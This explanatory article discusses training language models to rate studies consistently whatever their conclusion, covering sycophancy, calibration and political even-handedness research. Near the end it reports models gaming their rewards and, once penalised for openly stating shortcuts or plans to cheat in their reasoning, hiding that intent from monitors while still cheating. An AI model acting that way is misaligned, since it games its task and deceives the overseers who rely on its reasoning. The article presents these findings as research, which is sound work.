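| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The gains for Gemini were small, perhaps because it was already fairly resistant. After training, the two Gemma models also did slightly better on a test of general knowledge, while Gemini's score fell by 1.2 points with one method and 2.5 with the other. It was important to train on the model's own fresh answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its knowledge score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

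Consistency training relies on the model already behaving well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models they had deliberately made sycophantic, and the training made them more sycophantic. It did reduce reward hacking, the exploiting of flaws in how a task is scored. They recommend removing sycophancy before training for consistency. Similarly, a model whose results-blind ratings already depend on the result it expects would learn to repeat those ratings more consistently.

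### A penalty on paired ratings

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) gives the general form of such training:

f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here x is a request, f is the model's answer, and g is a change that shouldn't matter. For sycophancy, the paper describes a penalty that applies when the user's hint changes and the answer changes with it. A developer could adapt this to studies with reversed conclusions:

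penalty = λ × average of (r₁ − r₂)²

The model's ratings of the same item in the two versions are r₁ and r₂, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the model's other training goals. If the model rates the adequacy of the 200-person sample 7 when crime fell and 4 when it rose, that pair adds 9, the square of the gap, to the average. A gap of 1 point adds only 1, so the penalty falls mostly on large gaps. Using the penalty on ratings of studies is a proposal; the published experiments trained models on other tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and political requests.

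The penalty should cover only ratings that must not change when the conclusion is reversed, such as those of the stated design and the power to detect an effect of a given size. It should leave out the estimated chance of an unseen flaw, which can reasonably change with the result. A second penalty could apply when ratings of the same version differ between users with opposite stances. It can cover unseen flaws too, because the official's hopes are not evidence about the police records.

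Random variation in the ratings causes a practical problem. If a model's repeated ratings of an item have a standard deviation of σ, and the developer averages n ratings of each version, then:

expected squared difference = (true gap)² + 2σ²/n

With a true gap of 0.3, σ of 0.5 and one rating of each version, the expected penalty is 0.09 from the gap plus 0.50 from noise, so noise accounts for about 85% of it. The model would mostly learn to vary its ratings less. Averaging 12 ratings of each version cuts the noise term from 0.50 to about 0.04.

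### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Items that may change need a different kind of training, which rewards the model for changing them by the right amount. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what turns out to be true. The Brier score, the most common one, is:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7, but 0.25 by saying 0.9.

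Igoe and colleagues used this score to train Qwen3 on biological hypotheses from EDB-Bio, their collection of 96,000 cases. Half of the hypotheses in the test are true, so always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Before training, Qwen3 did worse than that, scoring 0.334 when it answered at once and 0.297 when it reasoned first. Claude Opus 5 (0.277) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.288) also did worse than 0.25. After training, Qwen3 improved to 0.193 when it answered at once and 0.207 when it reasoned first.

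The training also reduced overreaction to single results. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new result moved a model's probability with how far it should have, given how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised the comparison as a slope, which is 1 when the changes are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. Qwen3's slope was 0.13 when it answered immediately, so its changes were about eight times too large in log-odds. After training, the slope was 0.89. Random variation in a model's answers lowers the slope, so the 0.13 may somewhat overstate the original overreaction.

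To test how much this would help in a field that the training didn't cover, the researchers trained a version of the model that outputs a number directly, leaving out one field at a time. The table gives its Brier scores in each omitted field.

| Omitted field | Before training | Trained on the other two fields | Trained on all three | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of drugs on cancer cells | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 70% |
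| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 46% |
| Genetic variants and human traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 26% |

The trained model still did slightly worse than a constant guess in one of the three fields left out of its training, and clearly worse in another. It had learned roughly how high its probabilities should be, but not how to tell true hypotheses from false ones in a new field. Even the rough level of its probabilities may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in every field.

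To train a model to estimate unseen flaws this way, a developer would need studies whose flaws are known but don't appear in the report. A simulation could supply these, for example by corrupting the matching of police records in 30% of studies. The model would then estimate the chance of a corrupted match after seeing each result. Igoe and colleagues suggest extending their approach to methodological notes and missing details, but so far they have trained models only on whether hypotheses are true. Given the limited transfer, a model trained on crime studies would probably need separate training for medicine.

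### How the training could go wrong

A model could avoid the penalty on paired ratings in an unwanted way, by giving every study the same score, such as 3 or 9 out of 10. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, faced a similar pair of shortcuts. They gave a model matching requests about opposing political subjects, such as gun control and gun rights, and rewarded both balanced treatment and helpfulness. On its own, the reward for balance pushed the model towards hedging and refusing everything, while the reward for helpfulness pushed it towards arguing for whichever side the request favoured.

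Phan and colleagues combined the two rewards and multiplied the reward for balance by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer earned little or nothing however balanced it was. Training on about 500 prompts of each kind raised Qwen3 14B's score for balance from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The final test used a different scoring model from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that Qwen3 had merely learned to produce answers that one model scores highly.

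For methods ratings, planted flaws could do the work of the second reward:

extra penalty = max(0, m − (r_sound − r_flawed))

If m is 2, the model avoids this penalty only by rating the sound study at least 2 points above its flawed copy. A model that rates both 3, or both 9, receives the full 2-point penalty. A very harsh model could still avoid the penalty by rating them 3 and 1, so the training also needs questions with known answers, such as how much power a sample of 200 has.

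The loss of justified suspicion is harder to prevent. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training. Before training, on questions they got wrong without help, the models followed a user's suggestion more than half the time, whether it was right or wrong. After training, they followed suggestions on these questions far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

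The researchers tried to fix this by changing the training answers to account for whether the suggestion was correct, but that mostly weakened the whole effect. A bare suggestion is not evidence, so a model that ignores a correct one hasn't reasoned badly, whereas ignoring a result in which the police re-arrested nobody would be a mistake. Still, the models evidently learned to discount the suggestion rather than judge whether it was correct.

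*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of trade-off. Measures that stopped models from giving in to unsupported pressure often made them worse at revising answers when the feedback contained real evidence. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the models, which may explain why they are so hard to separate.

Training a model on cues that don't predict the right answer seems to work better. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model cues that were equally likely to support right and wrong answers, then penalised it for following wrong cues without rewarding it for agreeing with right ones. The model became more accurate when the cue was misleading and did as well as before when the cue was correct. A developer training a model to judge studies could similarly mix ordinary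 reversed pairs with pairs in which one result exposes a flaw, and require the model to lower the relevant rating only in the second kind.

A trained model may also be fair only in the format it trained on. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When they tested with the cue at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the original bias. Training with cues in several positions helped when the cue came at the end, but in one model it halved the benefit when the cue came at the start. A model trained on studies with the result in the abstract might still change its ratings when the result appears only in a table, or when the official mentions the hoped-for answer after pasting in the paper.

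Training could also remove the bias from a review's text but leave it in the decision. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training accident at Google that suggests how this might happen. Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from an earlier, deliberate experiment by OpenAI researchers. When they penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

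Neither model was judging studies, but a reward for even-handed text could have a similar effect. A model rewarded for writing the same criticisms of both versions of the rent study could list the same three weaknesses in each review and still recommend rejecting only the version in which crime rose. The penalty should therefore apply to the ratings and not to the written reasoning. Tests should also cover outcomes that the training didn't target, such as the recommendation and the smallest sample the model would find convincing.

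### What developers say they want

Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic publishes an aim that is more relevant to conclusion swaps. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid motivated reasoning and to scrutinise convenient conclusions as strictly as inconvenient ones, and ideally more strictly.

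The constitution states a goal but doesn't measure whether Claude meets it. Anthropic has also published a test of political even-handedness, which pairs requests from opposing sides of a dispute and compares how the model handles them. A conclusion swap uses the same kind of pairing, but Anthropic's test covers help with political tasks. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still apply a much stricter sample-size standard to a study that finds rent support raises crime than to one that finds the opposite.
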